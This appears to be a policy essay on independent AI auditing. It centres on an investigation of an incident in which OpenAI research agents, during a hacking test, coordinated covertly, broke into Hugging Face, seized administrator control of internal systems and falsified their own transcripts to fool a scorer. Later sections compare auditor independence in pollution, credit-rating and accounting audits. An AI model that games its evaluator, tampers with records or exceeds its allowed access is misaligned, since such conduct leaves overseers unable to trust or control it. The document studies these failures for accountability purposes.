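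OpenAI agreed at the outset that the report could describe its scope and terms in general, but OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public. METR later obtained limits on redaction from Anthropic, but this agreement had no comparable limits. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' raw reasoning, while the private version that the investigators wrote for OpenAI had over a hundred. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and labelled them as paraphrases. They left out one passage they wanted to cite, about an agent's doubts that a trick would work, because it was not among the thirty and they were too unsure of its meaning to paraphrase it. A quota like this does the most harm with ambiguous passages, because a sceptical reader would most want to see those in the original.

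OpenAI also removed the size of the agents' budgets, parts of the investigators' method, and some context about how it had trained and used the research model. According to the first page, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it.

### The first visit: transcripts that OpenAI had selected

The investigators began on the evening of 29 July with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and a partial reconstruction of the message board where the agents left notes for one another, with about 150,000 entries. They asked for more so that they could form their own picture of the incident. OpenAI gave them about 200 more transcripts and then, late on the last day, the full record of the board, which had 1.2 million entries. Most of these entries were fragments of files. After the investigators reassembled them, the board contained roughly 63,000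 messages and 6,000 files.

The investigators wrote part of a draft in the building. OpenAI sent it to them the next morning, 1 August, and they finished it elsewhere and submitted it that evening. They wrote in the draft that they could not draw confident conclusions. They were unsure how OpenAI had picked the transcripts and how much of the attack the transcripts contained, and they had barely had time to open the full message board.

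OpenAI invited the investigators back to settle some of these doubts. On 3 August they sent OpenAI a detailed list of data that would give them more assurance, but marked it as optional. They were willing to proceed with the data they had, provided the report described the gaps. OpenAI accepted, saying it would need much more time to reconstruct everything on the list. The investigators made a real concession by accepting less complete data to save time, before they had any estimate of how much would be missing.

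### The second visit: measuring what was missing

On 5 and 6 August the investigators learned how OpenAI had assembled the transcripts, which by then numbered about 285. Staff had searched for "indicators corresponding to intrusion steps", such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses or the weaknesses the agents had used. This is a sensible way to find intruders quickly, but nobody could tell from the results how many participants the search had missed.

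The investigators estimated how much of the agents' activity the transcripts covered by checking them against the message board, where the agents had written to one another. Each transcript recorded what one agent had done, including writing messages, so a message should be traceable if the transcript of the agent that wrote it was in the collection. The investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the moment when an agent wrote each one. The share they could trace is their estimate of the coverage. Financial auditors do something similar when they pick payments at random from a bank statement and check whether the client has supplied the matching invoices.

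Of the 100 messages, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators could trace 3 of the 15.

Because the sample is small, a result of 3 out of 15 is compatible, by the usual calculation, with a true coverage of anything from about 4% to 48%. A failed search also doesn't prove that the author is missing, since the searcher may have overlooked it. OpenAI later searched harder for the same 15 messages and found 6. It then repeated the test with 2,000 messages, narrowed them to about 300 that were very clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of those. Allowing for some matches that the search had missed, it estimated the coverage at roughly 30%.

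The figures differed, but they all indicated that the investigators had seen less than half of the relevant activity. The report they submitted on 7 August, before they had OpenAI's figure, already warned that they might be missing important events for this reason.

Auditors often have to write that they may not have seen everything. Readers tend to skim over this caveat, and developers can easily accept it, because it applies to almost any audit. An estimate that the auditor saw less than a third of the relevant evidence is much harder to ignore. It also gives both sides something to argue about other than the auditor's suspicions. OpenAI could check the estimate, and to its credit it did so with a bigger sample and told the investigators the result, which reflected badly on the collection it had given them.

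OpenAI told the investigators this on 12 August and invited them back to analyse a fuller set of data it had since gathered. The next day they sent a new proposal setting out what they would need to verify that this set was complete. OpenAI replied on 14 August that it could provide most of what they needed.

### The third visit: a nearly complete record

On 15 and 16 August OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. This time staff took the two models' ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July and kept every one that matched a search for the main message board, so no one at OpenAI had to judge which agents were relevant. This brought the investigators' collection to about 1,300 transcripts.

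The investigators ran the tracing test again on 100 messages. They found the exact action that had produced 93 of them. For another 6, they found an agent in the collection that had probably written the message or a program that sent it. They could not trace the remaining message. They concluded that agents in their collection accounted for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. That is slightly more confident than the sample alone justifies, since 99 out of 100 is compatible with a true figure a little under 95%, but coverage had clearly gone from poor to very good. Because many transcripts had gaps or broke off early, the investigators estimated that they could read a bit over 90% of the activity.

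The test covers only the main board, but the agents also communicated elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that this board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that went through the same internal system. Wijk and colleagues found this consistent with what they had seen but did not investigate it carefully. Agents might also have altered the board's record before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, since some of them had enough control of the system by then to delete or edit messages. The investigators thought this was unlikely to have made a material difference but could not rule it out.

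A more basic limit is that both records came from OpenAI. A developer that wanted to hide an episode could remove the messages from one record and the transcripts from the other, and the test would still give a high score. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this. It attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction. The test can catch careless or skewed selection, but it offers much less protection against deliberate deception.

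### What the missing transcripts changed

After the second visit, the investigators knew that the agents had cooperated, but they were still very unsure how sophisticated the cooperation was. The messages were terse, full of abbreviations, and hard to understand without knowing what the agents were working on. For example, the investigators took "PHASEONE", a term on the board, for a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. On the third visit, they learned that it was a name, usually for one agent with a large budget that was coordinating hundreds of others. They now had nearly all the transcripts, so they could see which agents had written and read particular messages, and work out how several large projects had grown and how one of them had led to the attack on Hugging Face.

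On the third visit, the investigators also discovered that some of the evidence was false. Agents had found ways to make a transcript show a command or result different from what had actually happened on the computer. The investigators found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the collection. An earlier scan for deceptive behaviour had missed the tampering, but they came across the first examples while following up that scan's results. They then scanned all the transcripts specifically for tampering. The new scan also missed cases, including one by the agent that had set up the message board, so the true share is probably higher.

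Every falsified entry the investigators found was a small test and obvious once someone looked. They searched for subtler or more extensive falsification and found none, but good falsification would be hard to detect, and they said they could not rule it out.

This finding affects all the others, because the transcripts were the main evidence of what the agents did. Investigators who stopped on 7 August would have treated the transcripts as accurate. The agents' stated aim was to fool an automatic scorer, and the investigators found hardly any reasoning about fooling people. But the agents were tampering with the records that people would later use to reconstruct the attack.

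The report also corrected the public account of the agents' motive. On 29 July Fortune (2026) described the models as looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. Others made the same mistake. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, published after the report came out, says its writer had been making it ever since the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of the exercises. But the agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for having obtained the answer in the wrong way, and the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. In fact, the version of the test that OpenAI was running made no such check, and the agents could have passed by handing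 in the answers.

The correction matters for preventing a repeat. The agents already had the answers and broke into another company to learn how to deceive their examiner. That is a different and more worrying problem than an attempt to steal the answers, which a developer could protect against by guarding them better.

### Three accounts of the same attack

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day as the investigators published theirs, and Hugging Face had published a technical timeline on 29 July. The three documents contain different information.

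| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 29 July | 26 August | 26 August |
| Main evidence | Its own systems | Its own systems, staff and transcripts, with advice from outside firms | Transcripts and messages that OpenAI supplied; interviews with its researchers |
| Period | The intrusion into its systems | May to late July | 26 June to 13 July, mostly from 7 July |
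| Most useful for | What the intruders did to Hugging Face | Early warnings, detection and containment | What the agents wrote, reasoned and did together |
| Main gap | What was happening inside OpenAI | No published outside check on its account of its own conduct | OpenAI's safeguards and response; everything after 13 July |

Hugging Face's timeline is more technical than OpenAI's account. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the timeline contains lines of code and evidence from the company's systems, while OpenAI's 37 pages are almost all text. She also noticed that OpenAI left out the prompt it had given the agents. Wijk and colleagues partly filled that gap by describing the instructions, which told each agent to use one particular weakness in its target and that it would fail if it used any other approach.

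The facts most embarrassing to OpenAI come from its own report. According to the report, agents began leaving one another messages during training runs in May, and an internal team saw some of this, along with forbidden internet access, late that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using an improvised message board, and the people on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal system, and the next day responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI put fixes in place and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, but the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped the significance of the message board, and by the evening of 8 July agents had built another one.

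Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with these missed signals, and OpenAI conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". The period that OpenAI set for the outside investigators included the alert of 27 June and the restart of 7 July, but the seven questions did not cover how OpenAI handled them. The investigators could ask what the agents did on those days but not whether OpenAI's staff should have acted differently. OpenAI disclosed more about its lapses than it had to, but readers have only its word that the list is complete. It brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike's role was to assist OpenAI's lawyers.

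The two August reports agree on the main points. Both identify the unreleased research model as the main participant, with GPT-5.6 Sol in a smaller role, and both connect the behaviour to tasks that the agents could not solve honestly. In a shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI accepted that the models had acted against the goals of their tasks. The two reports do not independently confirm each other, however, because both relied on OpenAI's records. OpenAI also read several drafts of the outside report by Wijk and colleagues and drew on their work for its own. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and did not check its claims.

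Agreement with Hugging Face is stronger evidence because Hugging Face had its own information about the attack. It reported cutting off the intruders on 13 July, and the transcripts show agents losing their access at that time. When OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files on 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials in response to its own breach. It had also found the address of an OpenAI system during its investigation. Each company therefore had part of the evidence linking the two incidents before they exchanged information.

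The reports also differ in places. According to OpenAI, the agents thought Hugging Face might hold useful material for their exercises, including solutions. That is closer to the old story that they were stealing answers than to the outside investigators' finding. The two accounts may both be right, since some agents could have begun by looking for answers and others joined later for different reasons, but readers have to work that out for themselves. The reports also give different figures for 10 July. OpenAI counts 14 Hugging Face user credentials that an agent found that day, while Wijk and colleagues mention two that worked. The difference matters little, but the two sides would probably have explained it if each had read the other's draft, and only OpenAI had the chance to do so.

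The most serious gap in what outside investigators saw is the week after 13 July. OpenAI reported that on 19 July agents escalated their access until they had administrator control of part of its research infrastructure. Some of them ran on a second unreleased model, from the same family as Astra, which OpenAI was about to launch. Platformer quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who pointed out that the public evidence is consistent with agents having set up lasting copies of themselves inside OpenAI, or even having copied a model out of the company, though he doubted that they had. OpenAI said that it removed the footholds it knew of and started rebuilding the affected systems. Those steps may well have been enough, but the outside investigators had no transcripts of this episode and could not check.

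The outside investigators also did not examine how the behaviour arose. OpenAI's own account suggests that it may have come from training. The company says it trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and that an unintended message board was available during part of that training. If the model learned the behaviour then, the lesson for other developers would mainly concern what they allow during training, and ExploitGym would matter less.

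### The dispute over the word "independent"

When the report appeared, critics online praised the investigators' work but objected to the terms they worked under. OpenAI had chosen the investigators and the dates, agreed to only seven questions, supplied the evidence and kept the right to redact. It would also decide whether to invite anyone after the next incident. These critics argued that nobody in other industries would call this an independent investigation, and that OpenAI was getting credit for one without undergoing it. Others thought the job was too big for three people in six days. One critic argued that the investigators should have publicly withdrawn when they found that they could not look into the origins of the attack.

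Wijk and colleagues disclosed most of these facts before anyone raised them. Their report describes the exclusions, the missing model and the power to redact. They also acknowledged relying heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack and made mistakes when reading transcripts. They stood by their substantive claims, but said that a wish not to discourage developers from inviting outsiders had affected their judgment calls while drafting. Readers are better off knowing this, but they still can't tell which sentences would have been different. OpenAI's comments went beyond secrets and errors and led to edits in structure, emphasis and tone. Unlike a redaction, a softened sentence leaves no gap that the investigators can point to.

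The agreed questions may have shaped the report's message more than any edit did. None of the seven was about how serious the incident was. Within days, Cotra wrote in a personal post that the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The absence of this judgment from the report doesn't prove that OpenAI toned it down, since something so speculative would have been out of place there anyway. But the public had to look outside the report to learn what one of the investigators thought the findings meant.

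There is a strong case for withdrawing. OpenAI had announced on 29 July that METR and Redwood were assessing the incident, so a public walkout would have been embarrassing, and this gave the investigators some bargaining power. They used it more mildly, by stating in each early draft what was missing, and OpenAI twice responded by inviting them back. The prospect of a published report saying that the investigators had seen only a minority of the activity may have influenced OpenAI, although it presented the third visit simply as a chance to study a more complete set. If the investigators had walked out after the first visit, the tracing test would not have happened. The public might also never have learned about the falsified transcripts, because, as Platformer noted, OpenAI had no obligation to publish this much detail.

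Supporters of the arrangement can reasonably cite the two extra visits as evidence that OpenAI wanted an accurate report. But the critics are right that both visits were at OpenAI's discretion. If OpenAI had not invited the investigators back after 6 August, they could not have insisted, and their report would have been based on roughly 30% of the activity in the attack.

Some of what the outside investigators could not study may still be recoverable, because OpenAI moved the saved copies of the research model into restricted storage. An investigator with enough authority could use them to test what the model's agents would have done in other circumstances.

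## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

AI developers usually choose their own auditors and sometimes pay them. The best evidence on whether this distorts audits comes from pollution control. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, in which the audited companies no longer chose or paid their auditors.

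### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required many of its dirtier industrial plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the ordinary system, the plant hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm was supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure the pollution in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and report the readings to the state regulator. To try to limit the conflict of interest, the court that set up the system required audit teams to have technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed false reports.

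Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the resulting information was unreliable, and audit prices suggested the same. A report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), and plants said they paid about 24,000 on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors could not have taken all the measurements they reported at the prices they charged.

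The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. For a randomly chosen half of them, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. The auditors knew that this might happen.
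- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed the same.

To score accuracy, the researchers took the difference between an auditor's reading and the repeat reading and divided it by the standard deviation of the repeat readings for that pollutant. They averaged the results separately for water and air, then averaged those two figures. An auditor whose readings all matched the repeats scored zero.

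The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges repeated readings at a sample of these plants too, without warning the auditors or affecting their pay. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' readings under both systems.

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particles in chimney gas and put 73% in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found 59% of the same group above the limit and 19% in that band. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the ordinary system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since auditors under the new system placed 39% of particle readings just below the limit, while the colleges found 14% there.

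Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year and 15 in the second year. These firms reported more pollution at plants the researchers had assigned to them than at plants that had hired them, so honest firms replacing dishonest ones can't alone explain the improvement. The researchers found a difference in the same direction within firms when they also used the repeat readings to adjust for real differences in pollution, but the sample was too small for a conclusive result.

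Plants under the new system also polluted less. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the research network the four researchers belong to, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The size of the estimate also depends on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. It fell to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings.

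The dirtiest plants probably responded most because the regulator was much more likely to take severe action against them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where it found pollution over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases just above the limit. More accurate audits seem to have changed behaviour where a plant had reason to fear such action.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got them together. The sample was too small to test each one separately, and Duflo and colleagues expected the changes to depend on one another. Random assignment does little if the fee is too low to pay for measurements. If auditors receive more money but nobody checks their work, they can keep the money or return some of it to the plant. Checks are a weak deterrent if auditors can still win clients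 by being known as lenient.

Two findings suggest that checking and rewards for accuracy mattered, not just the source of the money. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when pay for accuracy began, but this comparison was not randomised, so something else might have changed at the same time. The second finding, which is more tentative, is that auditors working under the ordinary system reported more accurately after the colleges had recently checked one of their plants.

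### Higher fees and compulsory rotation

Reformers often suggest two simpler changes, paying auditors more and making companies change auditors regularly. Neither looks very effective by itself.

Gujarat had compulsory rotation before the experiment began. An audit firm had to leave a plant after three years, but it still needed other plants to hire it, so it had a reason to be lenient. The rule didn't prevent false reports, though they might have been even more common without it. It applied to every plant, so the experiment didn't test its effect. In 2002, three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, supported rotation for company auditors. Congress left it out of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, its main reform of auditing after the accounting scandals of that period.

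The firms that worked under both systems in Gujarat had the extra fee income either way, but they reported more truthfully only at the plants they had been assigned. Duflo and colleagues also cite a 2003 study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires by Di Tella and Schargrodsky, which found that higher wages reduced corruption only when officials faced a reasonable chance of an audit. They describe the wider evidence on higher pay without monitoring as mixed.

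A fee that is too low is still a problem, because an auditor can't report what it couldn't afford to measure. In Gujarat, the low price was a sign that the audits were poor. Buyers of AI audits could check prices in a similar way. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the cheapest level of audit they describe would cost at least $300,000, so an audit sold for a small fraction of that probably involves much less work.

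### Credit ratings and company audits

Credit-rating agencies assess how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and the borrower commonly pays for the rating. Duflo and colleagues summarise two studies of whether this biases the result. In 2011, Griffin and Tang compared two teams inside one agency that both judged bundles of loans known as CDOs. The team that monitored the debt was more accurate than the team closer to the business side, and the gap predicted later downgrades. In the same year, Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that an agency paid by borrowers and an agency paid by investors gave to the same companies. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by borrowers plausibly had more business at stake.

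Neither study randomly assigned who paid, so the agencies or teams may have differed in other ways. But a difference in methods alone would not easily explain why the gap between the two agencies grew with the amount of business at stake. The result also suggests that the whole future relationship with a client influences an auditor, and the fee for the current job may be a small part of that relationship.

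Company audits have a different safeguard, which is inspection of the auditors. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) reviews a selection of each large firm's audits every year. It counts an audit as seriously deficient if the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. This doesn't necessarily mean that the company's accounts were wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) states in its report on Deloitte. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives these rates of seriously deficient audits for the six largest firms.

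| Firm | Deficient in 2023 | Deficient in 2024 | Deficient in 2025 | Audits inspected in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% | 64 |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% | 64 |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% | 64 |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% | 64 |
| Big Four together | 26% | 20% | 8% | 256 |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% | 29 |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% | 27 |

Inspectors choose most of these audits because they look risky, so the rates do not describe a typical audit. Other parts of the profession do worse. The PCAOB put the rate across all the firms it inspected at 39% in 2024, and inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage-firm audits they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

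Client companies paid all the auditors, yet the rates ranged from 5% to 86%. Client payment therefore cannot explain most of the variation, and a firm's resources, its competence and pressure from inspectors must matter a good deal. The figures do not show that client payment is harmless, because they include no comparable group of auditors paid by someone else.

It is also unclear how much of the latest improvement is real. George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, questions the improvement in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). He calculates that if the trend since 2022 had continued, the Big Four's rate would have been about 17% in 2025 instead of 8%. Over the preceding year or so, the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Firms can privately challenge findings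 in a draft report, and the board can then change them. Kramer suspects that this happened, partly because the final reports on the four firms were dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas the previous year's reports all had the same date.

Kramer admits that his explanation is speculative, and EY attributes its result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The Big Four's rate was nearly as low in 2020 (12%) and 2021 (16%), according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. This weakens his case a little, because he measures his trend from close to its peak. Inspectors also fault two-thirds of brokerage audits, so they are clearly not passing everything. But the law keeps the draft reports and the firms' challenges secret, so outsiders can't tell whether his explanation is right. An inspector of auditors can itself lose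 its independence, and if its process is confidential, the public may see only the improved results.

### What carries over from Gujarat to AI

The Gujarat result supports the general claim that the same auditor can report differently when someone else controls its work and pay. But the 80% figure should not be applied to AI, because many of the Gujarat auditors were apparently inventing readings. METR has published findings that must have been unwelcome to its hosts, so it starts from a much better position and has less room to improve.

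The reform is also harder to copy because some findings of an AI audit can't be checked by repeating a measurement. The colleges in Gujarat could measure the same chimney again a few days later and treat the result as the truth. An AI inspector can likewise rerun a test of hacking skill if the developer keeps the model and the auditor records the prompts and settings, but can't check a judgement that the risk of catastrophe is low in this way. Paying auditors for accuracy would therefore work only for the measurable parts of an audit, and might tempt them to neglect the rest.

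The Gujarat regulator could also close a plant. A frontier developer that receives a bad audit often faces little more than embarrassment, so even an honest auditor might not change the developer's behavior.

### Dependence on access

In Gujarat, a plant that failed to submit an audit risked losing its water and electricity, but AI auditors usually work by invitation. Even an auditor that takes no fee therefore has a reason to protect future invitations, as METR and Redwood acknowledged in their Hugging Face report. The ratings study by Strobl and Xia is a reason to take this incentive seriously, because a nonprofit evaluator depends on access to the next model roughly as a ratings agency depends on its next contract. Access may matter more, because an evaluator that loses a client can look for another, while only one company can grant access to Claude.

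The most direct remedy is a legal right of access for auditors that the developer did not choose. India's Environment Audit Rules (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025) include a version of this right. An auditor assigned by a public authority may enter the site, take samples and obtain any documents it needs. An equivalent for AI might cover internal models, transcripts and interviews with staff. This would require legislation and expose trade secrets to people the developer had not approved. A developer could also comply slowly or supply records that were hard to use. Without a law, a contract could guarantee access for several years and require the developer to give public reasons for ending it early. That would make it harder for the developer to punish an auditor for one harsh report, although it could still refuse to renew the contract.

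Auditors who get free use of a developer's models depend on the developer in a similar way, but this is easier to fix. A common fund could buy access at the ordinary price for any accredited auditor, which would require no new legal powers.

Mandatory audits would still miss some developers. In the Gujarat study, around 30% of plants submitted no audit in a given year. Some did not qualify or had closed, but the researchers suspected that especially dirty plants were avoiding audits. The problem is probably worse for voluntary AI audits, because developers with less to hide are more likely to invite auditors. An average of published audits would therefore make the industry look safer than it is.

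### Pooled payment and outside appointment

If the fee comes from a common pool, a developer can't withhold it from an auditor it dislikes. But somebody then has to decide how much each company contributes and what each audit is worth. A compulsory levy under public control would leave auditors less dependent on the industry than a fund the companies run themselves, but it would require legislation. Pooled payment also does little to make auditors independent if the developer still picks the auditor, because the auditor needs that developer to pick it again.

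For that reason, someone other than the developer should appoint the auditor. In 2015 Gujarat's regulator began using software to assign auditors at random throughout the state, with plants paying a fixed price, a change J-PAL credits to the experiment. The text of India's 2025 rules extends random assignment to the whole country, but another clause still lets auditors take on work "upon assignment by the project proponent", the company responsible for the site. The rules also leave audit fees to later guidelines. If companies can use that clause to choose their auditors and negotiate the price, the national system will share much of what made the old Gujarat system unreliable. The Law and Other Things article *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in transparency and in how authority is allocated could undermine the auditors' credibility.

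Random assignment would be harder in AI than in a textile mill, because an auditor needs time to learn how a developer's systems work and the developer has to trust it with secrets. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year in complex settings, where an auditor must first learn a client's books. Auditors would then have to learn new systems less often, but they would have more time to become friends with the developers.

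A regulator that appointed auditors could match them to tasks better than a lottery could. But an auditor that wanted more work would then have to please the regulator instead of the company it audits. This could be just as harmful if the government were eager for its own companies to win the AI race. A lottery among accredited auditors is less open to such pressure, although somebody still decides who is accredited.

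### Staff, other business, donors and shares

People move between AI developers and the organisations that audit them. Someone who has trained frontier models knows where problems tend to be, but may also go easy on former colleagues or hope to be hired back. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for moves in both directions. These periods reduce the supply of experts, who are already scarce in this field. A two-year ban on returning to industry might also deter good candidates from becoming auditors, especially if nobody compensates them for the lost salary.

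An easier alternative is recusal, where people stay out of decisions about a former employer, but this helps public trust only if the public knows it has happened. In Kramer's account of the PCAOB, the board's chair, his chief of staff and the SEC official who can rule on firms' appeals all used to work for EY, the firm whose results improved most. Kramer does not claim that they intervened on EY's behalf. He asks whether they recused themselves, and neither the PCAOB nor the SEC had volunteered an answer.

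Duflo and colleagues note that some scholars have argued that auditors who are deeply involved with a client find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. The results from Gujarat give some grounds for optimism, because the same auditors became much more truthful when their incentives changed. But those auditors spent about three days a year at each plant, while embedded evaluators may spend months among people they like and whose worries they share. Better incentives may do less to keep them impartial. Moving evaluators between developers every few years would help, but they would lose some of the knowledge that makes embedding useful.

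Other business between auditor and developer is easier to regulate. India's rules forbid auditors to examine their own work, and American law restricts the other services an accounting firm may sell to a company it audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that helps design an AI developer's safety controls and then assesses them. She points out that the White House accord doesn't define independence or say how to handle conflicts. Her own company sells accredited AI assurance and could gain from stricter rules, but the gap she describes is real. A narrow ban on auditing one's own work has little downside, because the developer can hire a different firm, while the broader ban in the evaluators' open letter has a bigger downside because it would exclude large firms.

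Donations and shares are harder to trace. An employee who leaves a developer may keep shares in it, then fund an auditor or work for one. Either way, they would lose money if a harsh report reduced the company's value. India's rules exclude any auditor who has, or ever had, a financial interest in the audited project. If applied literally to AI, this rule would permanently bar anyone who had once owned shares in the developer, including many of the people best able to understand its systems. Requiring auditors to sell their shares before starting an audit would probably achieve most of the benefit.

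A public register could list each auditor's donors, shareholdings, previous jobs and free use of models. This is the cheapest remedy and the easiest to introduce, since auditors could begin without waiting for a law. Brundage and colleagues want disclosure of financial relationships to be mandatory. But a register doesn't change the incentives, and most readers can't judge whether, say, a donation from a former employee should make them doubt a finding. It would be more useful to a body that could bar auditors with conflicts of interest from taking the job.

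That body might also inspect audits, as the PCAOB does. Unlike the other remedies, inspection deals with carelessness as well as bias. But it would give another group access to confidential evidence, and inspectors would need to be about as skilled as the auditors. The Gujarat experiment suggests that inspectors needn't repeat the whole audit, since auditors there faced checks on only a fifth of their readings. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the whole reform cost about $1,300 extra per plant, against benefits of $7,300 from lower pollution. There is no comparable estimate for AI, where access and expertise are far more expensive but a missed danger might also do far more harm.

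### Whether there are enough AI auditors

One objection to outside appointment is that there are too few competent AI auditors to assign. If only one organisation can assess whether a model is deceiving its developer, random assignment will always select that organisation.

In Gujarat, 42 audit firms were active in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second. In both years they offered more capacity than the new system could use, presumably because the work paid properly. AI auditing could not expand as quickly, because people who can assess a frontier model are harder to find than environmental engineers. But secure funding for several years would probably attract people who now take better-paid jobs at AI developers.

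Demand is also small, because only a handful of companies build frontier models. Four of them took part in METR's pilot assessment. A few capable teams could audit them all, particularly if each assignment lasted several years. The shortage is within each specialism. METR and SecureBio can't replace each other, for example, because METR specialises in AI agents and SecureBio in pathogens. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors form consortia or subcontract when one organisation lacks the expertise. Desai similarly argues that technical evaluators know how models behave, while assurance firms know how to examine a company's controls. An appointing body could therefore assign a team with both skills, although a larger team costs more and gives more people access to secrets.

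The proposed cooling-off periods, bans on past shareholders, and bans on embedded evaluators working at two companies at once would all worsen the shortage of auditors. With half a dozen qualified auditors, strict versions of all three might leave nobody to appoint. It would make sense to start with the conflicts that matter most, such as current shareholdings and auditing one's own work, and tighten the rules as the field grows.

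The objection is much stronger against random selection than against outside appointment. If METR were the only qualified candidate for a job, a public body could still appoint it for a fixed term, pay it from a pool and guarantee its access. The developer would get the same auditor as before, but could no longer dismiss it for an unwelcome report. Duflo and colleagues list the loss of this power among the likely reasons the Gujarat auditors became more truthful, and taking it away doesn't require many auditors. A sole auditor would still have some power to set its own price and standards, and the appointing body could not easily threaten to replace it. Inspection would then matter more, and the inspectors would have to come from another organization.

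## What goes wrong when everyone relies on one investigator?

Even an auditor with no ties to the developer can be wrong. If several auditors study the same question separately and disagree, readers learn that the answer is uncertain, but with a single report they have no such warning. They may also read more into the report than its author intended, repeat it until it seems well established, or stop checking for themselves because a respected outsider has already looked.

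### Different answers from the same data

Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, asked 29 teams of researchers whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. All the teams had the same data, which covered 2,053 players in the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain, and the 3,147 referees they had met during their careers. Each team chose which other factors to adjust for, such as a player's position or the tendency of some referees to send off more players than others, and the 29 teams used 21 different combinations.

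The teams reported their results as odds ratios, where 1 means no link between skin tone and red cards. The median estimate was 1.31, meaning the odds of a red card were 31% higher for the darkest-skinned players than for the lightest. Estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. Twenty teams found a statistically significant link and nine did not.

Differences in the analysts' expertise, prior beliefs and peer-rated quality explained little of the spread in their answers. The spread remained even though each team had commented on the others' methods without seeing their results and could then change its own approach, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data*. Someone who saw all 29 answers could reasonably conclude that there was a modest link, but someone who saw only one might have concluded that there was no link,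 or that the odds nearly tripled.

In 2020, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams the same brain scans and asked them to test nine hypotheses about which regions were active. The scans came from 108 people deciding whether to accept gambles, as *fMRI data of mixed gambles* describes. No two teams processed the scans in the same way. About 84% of the teams said yes to one hypothesis and about 6% said yes to each of three others, so on those four a single team would probably have given the majority answer. On each of the other five, between 21% and 37% said yes, so anyone who hired one team at random would have had at least a one in five chance of getting the answer most teams rejected.

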